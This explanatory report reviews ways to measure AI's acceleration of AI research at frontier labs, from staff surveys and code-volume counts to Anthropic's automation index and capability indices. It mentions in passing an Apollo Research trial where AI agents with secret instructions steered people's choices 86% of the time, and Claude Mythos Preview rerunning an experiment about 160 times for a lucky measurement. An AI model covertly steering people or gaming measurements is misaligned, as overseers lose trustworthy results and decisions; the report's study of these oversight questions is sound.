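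METR considers value closer to an employee's contribution to progress, which it sees as what matters. It suspects that Anthropic's staff think of their current tasks when they answer survey questions, which would inflate the result. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as getting 20–40% "more done in the same time". An employee who built a dashboard could truthfully choose such an answer even if the dashboard wasn't worth building.

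Despite careful wording, two value questions that METR had designed to give nearly the same result got noticeably different answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views on AI.

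METR tried to check the answers by asking how much pay respondents would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of that month's salary. This seems roughly in line with a large gain, but METR calls it weak evidence because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer, and the salaries were an AI model's guesses based on each person's employer and location. METR suggests making the choice real in future by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

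The respondents estimated in retrospect that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3. Developers in METR's first trial believed their gain was similar in the same period, but they were actually working more slowly with AI. If everyone exaggerated by the same proportion as those developers, Anthropic's figure of 4 would shrink to about 2.7 and the median answer of 2 on value to about 1.3. But there is little reason to think the proportion is constant. It comes from 16 people using tools that were new to many of them, and people may judge better with practice or when the effect is bigger.

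### Survey evidence in a risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

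METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but a regulator reading only the original report would have had no good way of knowing that.

METR recommended larger samples and finer answer options. In the later survey of technical workers, it also advised companies to ask managers or staff who study productivity, since they might be less biased about the value of workers' output than the workers themselves.

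The poll on Mythos Preview had a larger sample. In February, Anthropic had cited its staff's answers as a sign of low risk, but this time the answers were high, and the company had to explain why they didn't mean that progress was speeding up dramatically.

### If the uplift were really fourfold

Ryan Greenblatt challenged that explanation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by an AI safety organisation. He takes a fourfold uplift to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with staff who had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. An uplift of that size ought to have a visible effect on the pace of progress. Greenblatt estimates the effect with a simple formula, in which *U* is the uplift and the computing power for experiments stays the same:

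$$\text{pace of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The exponent of 0.55 accounts for faster staff still sharing the same chips. The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent and thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are both somewhat plausible.

| Uplift | Pace if the exponent is 0.3 | Pace if it is 0.55 | Pace if it is 0.7 |
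|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 5.40 | 9.15 |

With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, a fourfold uplift makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, not far below the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. Greenblatt doubted that the uplift was that large. His rough guess was 1.55, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes progress about 18% faster, which matches Amodei's guess, though Amodei was speaking before Mythos Preview existed. If Greenblatt became convinced that the uplift was fourfold, he would expect automated coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years, mostly because he would conclude that the models were already more capable than he had thought.

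Anthropic also cited the need for chips to test promising ideas. It estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it was observing. If the exponent relating uplift to progress is constant, a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only about 30%. Greenblatt finds that very hard to believe, and even with his lowest exponent, an uplift of about 21 would double the pace. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate. Greenblatt also considered that the company might only have meant that the uplift its staff report would have to reach 40 on the survey's loose scale, which would make the claim hard to test.

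Survey respondents can also sincerely report a fourfold gain from AI when the company as a whole speeds up little, because by Amdahl's law the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. People who have just received a better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their day and now go quickly, and only later notice what is holding them up instead. A well-run company would move people to whatever is slowest, so this reason for discounting their answers weakens with time.

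Anthropic pointed out that its record of capability gains up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt answered that if weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one should speed it up more. Anthropic had looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each time, the contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind.

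Kwa (2026) puts the uplift higher than Greenblatt does, inferring about 2.5 from the volume of code at Anthropic. He also uses Greenblatt's exponent but leaves out training runs, and finds that an uplift of about 3.5 is enough to double the pace of research and development. Greenblatt estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole takes an uplift of 5.3. Policymakers who write a rule that refers to a doubling therefore have to specify whether they mean research and development or AI progress as a whole.

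Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent on it, and the company later released more details. He would also prefer that an outside body run the surveys and question staff who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. His formula provides a check on their answers. By that formula, the twelvefold gains that some staff reported in October 2026 would have made progress nearly three times as fast. That is at the top of METR's range for the company that month, before subtracting anything for causes other than AI.

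## Company records of code, agents and experiments

AI companies also have records that don't depend on anyone's opinion of how much AI helps. They can count the code their staff add, the hours their AI agents run and the experiments their researchers start. These counts are easy enough to repeat every month, but it is hard to say what they mean for research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI warned that its own figures for the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely they track research progress.

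Nearly all of these counts are ratios, and either part of a ratio can change while research stays the same.

| Count | Numerator | Denominator | What could raise it with no gain in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Code attributed to AI | All code merged | AI takes more lines to do the same thing |
| Code per person | Lines merged per day | People who contribute code | Longer code, or occasional contributors stopping |
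| Agents at once | Agents running at the same moment | None, or one researcher | Agents that wait or duplicate each other's work |
| Agent workdays | Hours that agents run, divided by eight | Human workdays, or calendar days | Slower models |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Experiments run | People who run experiments | More chips, smaller experiments or repeats |

### The share of code that AI writes

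Google has reported that AI writes 25%, then 50% and then 75% of its new code. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that it was over 90% in September, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

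The rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a change of definition. The May figure covers lines that Anthropic merged into its production code and could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders had already estimated 90% or more for all code, including scripts and experiments, and The Decoder reported that estimate in June in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The prospectus refers to "contributions" without defining the word, as Infobae points out, so it could mean lines, edits or whole sets of changes. The company also warns investors that no outside party has verified several of its internal metrics.

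People did not necessarily write the rest, since Anthropic acknowledges that its tracking has gaps and that the unattributed lines include code that other software generated automatically. Its figures for code volume suggest that these account for much of the unattributed code. Engineers were by then merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. If people had typed 20% of that code, each engineer would have written 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company where one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

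By the third quarter the volume was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers typed no more than they did in 2024, people wrote only about 2% of the code, and most of the remaining 10% reflects gaps in the tracking or other software.

AI's share of lines written also rises when a model writes longer code to do the same work. Suppose people and AI each write 500 lines, and a new model then uses 1,000 lines to do what the old one did in 500. AI's share rises from 50% to 67%.

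### How much code each person merges

Anthropic gives the baseline for its eightfold figure as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple. The denominator is everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average falls if managers or sales staff start writing a little code and rises again if they stop. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that managers at Anthropic have doubled their number of commits.

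The average rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* also reports the figure of more than 45 for July to September, which would mean that output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. METR estimated the whole company's acceleration in October, from all causes, at about 2 times.

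### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In a note of July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they merge 8 times as much code. He assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

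In the simplest version of the model, the uplift *U* depends only on the increase in code, *M*, and the share of time that used to go on coding, β (a different quantity from the β in the growth equation):

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

A researcher who spent 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work keeps the same schedule, but now produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. With β at 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

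The uplift depends heavily on how much of the week coding is assumed to take. It would be about 1.9 at 30%, exactly 2 at a third, and 4.3 at 70%. Kwa kept β at 0.5 throughout and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

He did vary the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between code and other research work. The simplest version sets σ to 1. The general version needs two equations, in which *g* is how many times faster coding has become:

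$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is 2 and β is 0.5, the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2. Substituting this into the second equation with *M* = 8 gives *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* is about 4.8 and *U* is about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are similar.

| σ | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
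|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code adds little without other work to go with it, so researchers move their time out of coding. They can then produce 8 times as much code only if coding has become enormously faster. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, so the uplift hardly changes as σ varies. Kwa rejects the first row because he finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code.

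This is also why he prefers records of code output to estimates of coding speed. If he had known only that coding was 8 times faster, his estimate of the uplift would have ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 for values of σ between 0.5 and 2.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments. If low-stakes work took up half of all coding time, AI would have to make low-stakes coding about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster to produce the eightfold total. The uplift would then be about 2.5, and it stays between 2.33 and 2.66 for low-stakes shares from 30% to 90%. Kwa leaves out any help AI might give with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

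### Longer code and less useful code

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in useful code. In the model with two kinds of code, adjusting for longer code alone could bring the uplift down to about 2 (1.84 to 2.08).

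Kwa doubts that code length explains more than about half of the eightfold increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and people who use the newer models don't find them much wordier. But he isn't confident, because researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which would let it grow longer.

The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. At METR, people have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. If people use their time sensibly, someone who spends an hour with AI on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand must expect it to be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of the value of 25 hours' work. But people may also write code because it has become more fun. And if much of the new code goes into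 Anthropic's products, it can be valuable to the company without improving research.

Nate Rush, a METR colleague who disagrees with Kwa, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave a roughly 2.5-fold increase in real code. By Kwa's simple formula, that is an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's rough guess of 1.55. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, but Anthropic would have to examine samples of its old and new code to settle the question.

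Kwa's model also gives much less precise answers as the volume of code grows, so an official would learn less from applying it to the newest data than in July. The uplift barely depended on σ then because 8 happens to be close to 7.4, where σ has almost no effect. With the third-quarter figure of 45 and β still at 0.5, the formula gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1 and 12.2 if σ is 2.

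### Agents and their working hours

OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent workday. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour day of human work. The count includes agents that run in parallel and agents started by other agents.

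By October the figure was 5.7, up from 0.5 in May, but the denominator had changed. Infobae reports the October figure per researcher per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five days a week, that is about 8 per human workday. The increase since August was therefore probably about 2.6-fold, rather than the 1.8-fold found by comparing the published numbers directly.

Running time is a poor measure of work done. The count would double if a new model took twice as long over the same tasks, and it could fall if OpenAI made its models respond faster. Running time may also include long periods when agents are idle. By August, the agents that Anthropic employees direct were working 6 times as many hours as the employees, but Business Today also reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, agents did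 only 1.2 hours of work for each human hour. If the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once waited that much, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment.

By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 4 agents at once and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press. These figures are daily peaks, so a researcher who runs 16 agents for a few minutes counts the same as one who runs them all day.

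Some companies also value their agent use at the prices they charge customers. Emberson analysed OpenAI's figures for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Anthropic's use has grown about as fast. Its value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, or about one doubling a month, and since April it has exceeded the company's staff costs, excluding pay in shares. These totals would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model.

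In its November update, OpenAI lists coding agents among the inputs to research, along with data, human labour and computing power. By itself, a rise in an input shows only that research is using more resources. If agent use doubles every month while models improve at a steady rate, each unit of agent time contributes less each month.

### Experiments per researcher

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than the number of lines of code. In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over the period.

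The average number of experiments per researcher leaves out researchers who run none. If ten people run 100 experiments between them, and five of them then hand all their experiments to the other five, the average doubles from 10 to 20 although the total is still 100. The average also includes repeated runs, like the 160 or so that Claude Mythos Preview made to get a lucky measurement.

OpenAI's records for August also show that a high experiment count can hide a change in what is being studied. On 7 August, the company tightened security around Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Experiments per person still reached a record high that month, because an experiment on an older model counts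 as much as one on the newest.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. The amount of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program, so agents could be making many decisions even if the planning share is small.

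### Counts that have run out of room

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI is now too high to show much further change. If AI doubles its output while people write the same amount, a share of 10% rises to 18%, but a share of 90% rises only to about 95%. At 98%, the same doubling adds one point, probably less than the measurement error. Google's 75% would rise to 86%, so its figure may remain useful for another one or two doublings.

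Other counts are also nearing their limits. More than two-thirds of OpenAI researchers already run at least 4 agents at once, so the company will soon have to report a higher threshold, such as 16. OpenAI also tracks how often researchers ask colleagues for technical help. Requests have fallen as agents take over troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This measure can't show further automation once requests reach zero.

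Code volume, agent hours and spending on agents have no fixed ceiling, and experiments per person can grow as long as a company keeps adding chips. But all of these measures can grow many times larger while the pace of research barely changes.

OpenAI considers the rate at which agents succeed at researchers' tasks potentially more useful, although harder to measure well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in the autumn, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. These rates have more room to rise than Anthropic's rate for the most open-ended coding tasks, which reached 76% in May, up 50 points in six months, with Claude as the judge. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* credits OpenAI with the most detailed data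 of this kind and criticises Anthropic for publishing less. Researchers tend to give better models harder tasks, so a success rate can stay flat while the models improve. To distinguish this from a real plateau, a company would have to record how difficult each task was and how much of it the AI did.

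## Grading research tasks by how much of them AI does

The closest thing yet to a direct measure of the automation share is an index built by listing the tasks that make up AI R&D, grading how much of each one AI does, and adding up the grades with a weight for each task. Epoch AI published a task list and a grading scale in June 2026. Anthropic reported its first figures on that scale in September, finding that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August. A figure like this depends heavily on the weights. In the invented example below, changing only the weights moves the index from 25% to 70%.

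### A list of what researchers do

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Its nearest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything such a researcher does.

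Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much more detailed list of tasks. Epoch's researchers worried that forecasts of AI progress extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. A test can show whether AI can fine-tune a small language model, for example, but not whether it can coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. They reviewed earlier studies, brainstormed, and listed more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", has three parts, each with its own list of tasks: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the service to customers reliable.

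They split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions among tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

The result can depend on how finely a list divides the work. If AI leads 1 of 10 tasks, its share is 10%. If someone splits that task into five and AI leads all five parts, its share becomes 5 of 14, or 36%, even though the work hasn't changed. Each task therefore needs a weight.

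### Six levels

Epoch's scale runs from 0 to 5, and Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table gives an invented example of each level for one task, monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI does | Watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | An engineer watches the charts and fixes every fault |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with look-ups, ideas or wording | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
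| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the errors, and the engineer checks it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI diagnoses a fault, and the engineer chooses and applies the fix |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI finds faults and prepares fixes for the engineer to approve |
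| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run healthy for weeks, and the engineer reads about it afterwards |

Epoch's researchers used the scale to rate current AI on every task in their list, and they describe these ratings as quite subjective. The border between AL3 and AL4 is especially debatable. For example, a researcher who writes two pages of instructions and then approves the result has directed the work closely, but only at the start, so one grader might choose AL3 and another AL4.

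At the top of the scale, the grade depends on how much the supervisor does. If supervisors approve nearly everything, work graded AL4 is AL5 in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which people worked with AI agents that had secret instructions to favour one option, and chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. A company could check how much its own supervisors do by recording how often they change or reject what AI gives them.

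The levels measure how much of the work AI does, and a higher level doesn't necessarily mean faster work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took longer when they could use AI, even though it did some of their work. The levels are also only a ranking. The step from AL1 to AL2 may be much smaller than the step from AL4 to AL5, so an average level of 3 doesn't mean that AI does 60% of the work. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting the share of work at or above a given level.

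### Anthropic's index

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright introduced Anthropic's R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, published by the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used internal records of work, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models graded the work on Epoch's scale, and the company then calculated what share reached each of the higher levels.

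Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. That 90% includes the 26% that Claude led (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so over 64% of the work was at AL3 and under 10% was below it. Anthropic found no measured part of its R&D in which Claude was fully autonomous. It describes AL5 as AI finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, building and testing a solution, and putting it into use without any human involvement. Epoch's definition is slightly less strict because it allows a little human involvement.

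Some accounts make the result sound larger than it is. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "drives" more than a quarter of the work. Pistillo and colleagues, in their report's summary, take the rise to mean that companies are increasingly handing decisions about safety and deployment to AI. The definition of AL4 doesn't support this, because a person still makes the request and approves the outcome. An AI system could lead 26% of the work without being involved in any deployment decisions. Later in the report, they describe decision-making as the part of R&D that companies have delegated least, with people still setting the overall direction and making the most consequential choices.

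The choice of records could push the index either way. Slack messages and documents probably miss much of what people settle in meetings or in their heads. If important decisions are more often spoken than written, the index will give them too little weight. Agents also produce far more text than people do, so a sample drawn from text could contain too much of the agents' work.

An official would also need to know what Anthropic counted as one piece of work and how it weighted the pieces to interpret the 26%. Neither Mint nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports this. Business Today does report that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate work that AI produced carries a risk.

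The speed of the rise also needs careful interpretation, because the share of tasks above a threshold can jump when many were just below it. Suppose AI did 45% of the work on each of 26 of 100 tasks in February and 55% in August. If "most of the task" means more than half, all 26 tasks move up to AL4 and the index gains 26 points, although AI does only 10 percentage points more of each task. Since most of Anthropic's work was at AL3 in August, another jump like this is possible, but AI could also improve a great deal within AL3 for a long time while the index hardly moves. The past growth rate is no guide, because a share that has reached 26% can't quadruple without going above 100%.

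### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI also used Epoch's framework to sort its agents' work by type for its September 2026 report, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's November report, *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier*, uses the same list of tasks but, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, gives success rates instead of automation levels.

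A success rate covers only the tasks that researchers hand to agents. Suppose a team has 100 analyses to do. It gives 10 to agents, which succeed at 9. Six months later it gives them 60, and they succeed at 36.

| | First month | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 10 | 60 |
| Tasks completed by agents | 9 | 36 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Share of all analysis done by agents | 9% | 36% |

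The success rate falls by a third while the agents' share of the work quadruples. Readers therefore can't convert OpenAI's success rates into an automation share unless the company also publishes how many tasks of each type its researchers do themselves. Success also needs a clear definition, since an agent that finishes after three corrections from a researcher is closer to AL3 than to AL5.

Anthropic's index has the opposite gap, because its levels show who did the work but not how well. Anthropic combined the two kinds of information in its Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude across the economy. To estimate how much of an occupation Claude could perform, it weighted the tasks Claude covered by how often Claude succeeded and how important each task was to the job. Including success rates changed the estimates. The same calculation for AI research would need levels, success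 rates and importance weights from one company, but so far Anthropic has published only levels and OpenAI only success rates.

### How the weights change the answer

In this example, a team spends 100 hours a week on five tasks. Its managers divide 100 points among the tasks according to how much each matters for the next model.

| Task | Level | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | AL2 | 5 | 35 |
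| Designing experiments | AL3 | 10 | 20 |
| Writing code | AL4 | 50 | 15 |
| Monitoring runs | AL4 | 20 | 10 |
| Interpreting results | AL3 | 15 | 20 |

AI leads two of the five tasks, writing code and monitoring runs. Its share is 40% if every task counts equally, 70% if tasks are weighted by hours, and 25% if they are weighted by importance. If agents succeed at only 80% of the coding and half of the monitoring, the importance-weighted share that AI leads successfully is 17%.

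The gap between how many hours a task takes and how much it matters may be typical of AI research. In interviews for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. If engineering takes up most of their hours, an index weighted by hours will rise early and give little weight to the work that remains.

Automation also changes the hours used as weights. Suppose AI improves at coding, so the team spends 10 hours a week on it instead of 50, while everything else takes as long as before. The team now works 60 hours, 30 of them on tasks that AI leads, so the index falls from 70% to 50% because AI improved. If the team also counts the 500 hours its agents spent on the code, the index rises to about 95%. The team could instead keep using the hours from before AI took over, as statisticians do when they measure prices with a fixed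 basket of goods. The index would then be stable, but its weights would no longer match how the team spends its time.

Companies would need better records to use hours as a measure. O\*NET's surveys ask workers how often they perform each task, so economists can estimate each task's share of a job. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, and that outside organisations build time-tracking software for them.

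Weights based on importance don't change when people save time, but they are opinions. A manager who thinks progress comes mainly from trying many things quickly will give coding more points than one who thinks it comes from a few good ideas. A more objective weight would be how much research output rises when a team gets 1% more of a task done, but that is hard to measure for one task, let alone 60. A company could instead publish the levels for each task and let readers apply their own weights. In the example, readers could work out all the figures from the table, but not from "70%" alone.

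### A low average and one automated line of research

An average over a whole company can also hide where the AI-led work is. For example, two laboratories might each have ten lines of research, with the same five tasks in each line and every task weighted equally.

At the first laboratory, AI leads one of the five tasks in each of six research lines and two of the five in each of the other four. At the second, it leads one task in each of nine lines and all five in the tenth. Both laboratories therefore report that AI leads 28% of tasks (14 of 50). But at the first, people still do or closely direct at least three tasks in every line. In the second laboratory's tenth line, people only supervise and approve, and the results of one experiment can lead to the next with very little human work in between.

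Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic found that nothing it measured was fully autonomous (AL5), but AI can lead every task in a line of research at AL4. The company's project on weak supervisors came close to this, as people chose the question and the scoring and agents did nearly everything else. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended compulsory reporting similar to Anthropic's.

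Pistillo and colleagues call these lines of research closed loops, which is too strong if the human supervisors are paying attention. A person who must approve each step can stop the loop and limits how fast it runs. The subject also matters, because fully AI-led research that makes code run faster on chips can speed up all of the company's other research, while fully AI-led testing of a customer product may have no effect on the next model. The flag is most useful if the company also reports what the research is for and how much computing power agents can use on it without permission.

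A high average can overstate how much AI speeds up research. If AI leads four of the five tasks in every line of research, the index is 80%, but every line still needs a person to do the fifth. By Amdahl's law, that task may limit how fast the whole laboratory can work.

### When the list goes out of date

Any fixed list of tasks describes how people did research when the list was written. Epoch gives the example of writing a memo on the main findings, a task that may disappear if AI systems share results in some other way. New tasks also appear. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

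Such changes can move the index even if AI's part in the existing work stays the same. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 equal pieces of work. If the company has agents do 20 extra pieces that nobody bothered with before, such as tidying old code, the index rises to 38%. If its staff instead add 20 pieces of checking, which they do mostly by hand, the index falls to 22%. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

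The objection is strong against a single percentage but weaker against a record of individual tasks. A company could publish two indexes every year, one for a fixed set of tasks and one for the work it currently does. If only the current-work index rose, AI would probably be adding new work. If the fixed index rose too, AI would be taking over work that people used to do. Whenever the company revised the fixed set, it could grade one month's work on both the old and new versions to show how much of any change in the index came from the revision.

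Epoch's list of research tasks leaves out some important ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that it includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could therefore hand that safety decision to AI, and an index based on the list wouldn't change. Epoch also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list based on human work would miss what mattered most.

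### Checking the raters

Wrong grades make the index inaccurate even if the list of tasks is good. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade work by other Claude models, and the graders may share those models' blind spots or accept an agent's own account of what it did. Random errors can also inflate the share of work graded AL4, because AL3 work is much more common than AL4 work. If 70% of the work is really at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and the rater puts a tenth of each at the other level, 7 points move up and 2 move down, so the company reports 25% at AL4 instead of 20%.

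The February figure is some evidence against large errors of this kind. If much of the work was already at AL3 by then, a rater that wrongly moved a tenth of it up to AL4 would have put far more than 1% there. This holds only if the same model graded both months with the same instructions, since a newer model might give the same work higher grades.

Outside evaluators could regrade a random sample without seeing the original grades. With 400 pieces of work and a true share of 26%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size could reveal a 10-point error in the index, but not a 2-point error. If the evaluators used both people and another company's model, they could also check whether the Claude models' grades favored Claude.

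Regraders who work from the same Slack messages will still miss whatever the messages leave out, so they would also need to ask the people involved. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them overall. People can more easily say what AI did on one task they finished yesterday.

An evaluator could also check the raters by including some cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory doesn't, and they propose similar tests for people who review AI agents' work. To create these cases, a few dozen researchers would log exactly what they and the AI did on particular tasks. The evaluator would then mix the ordinary records of those tasks, without the logs, into the next batch for grading.

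## Capability gains from one model generation to the next

An automation index describes how a developer makes its models. To find out whether the models are improving faster, an official has to compare them and see whether each one gains more than the last or arrives sooner. This comparison requires a scale that covers several years of models, and analysts mostly use capability indices and time horizons.

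### How a capability index works

No single test can compare many generations, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later ones score close to 100% on easy ones. An index connects the tests through models that have taken several of them. The usual formula comes from the statistics of school examinations. It gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a test with difficulty *D*:

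$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The number *a* measures how sharply a test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer adjusts each model's *C* and each test's *D* and *a* until the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible.

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 155 scores 73%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 165 scores 95%. Each model's capability is 5 points higher than that of the one before, but the gains in test score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7.

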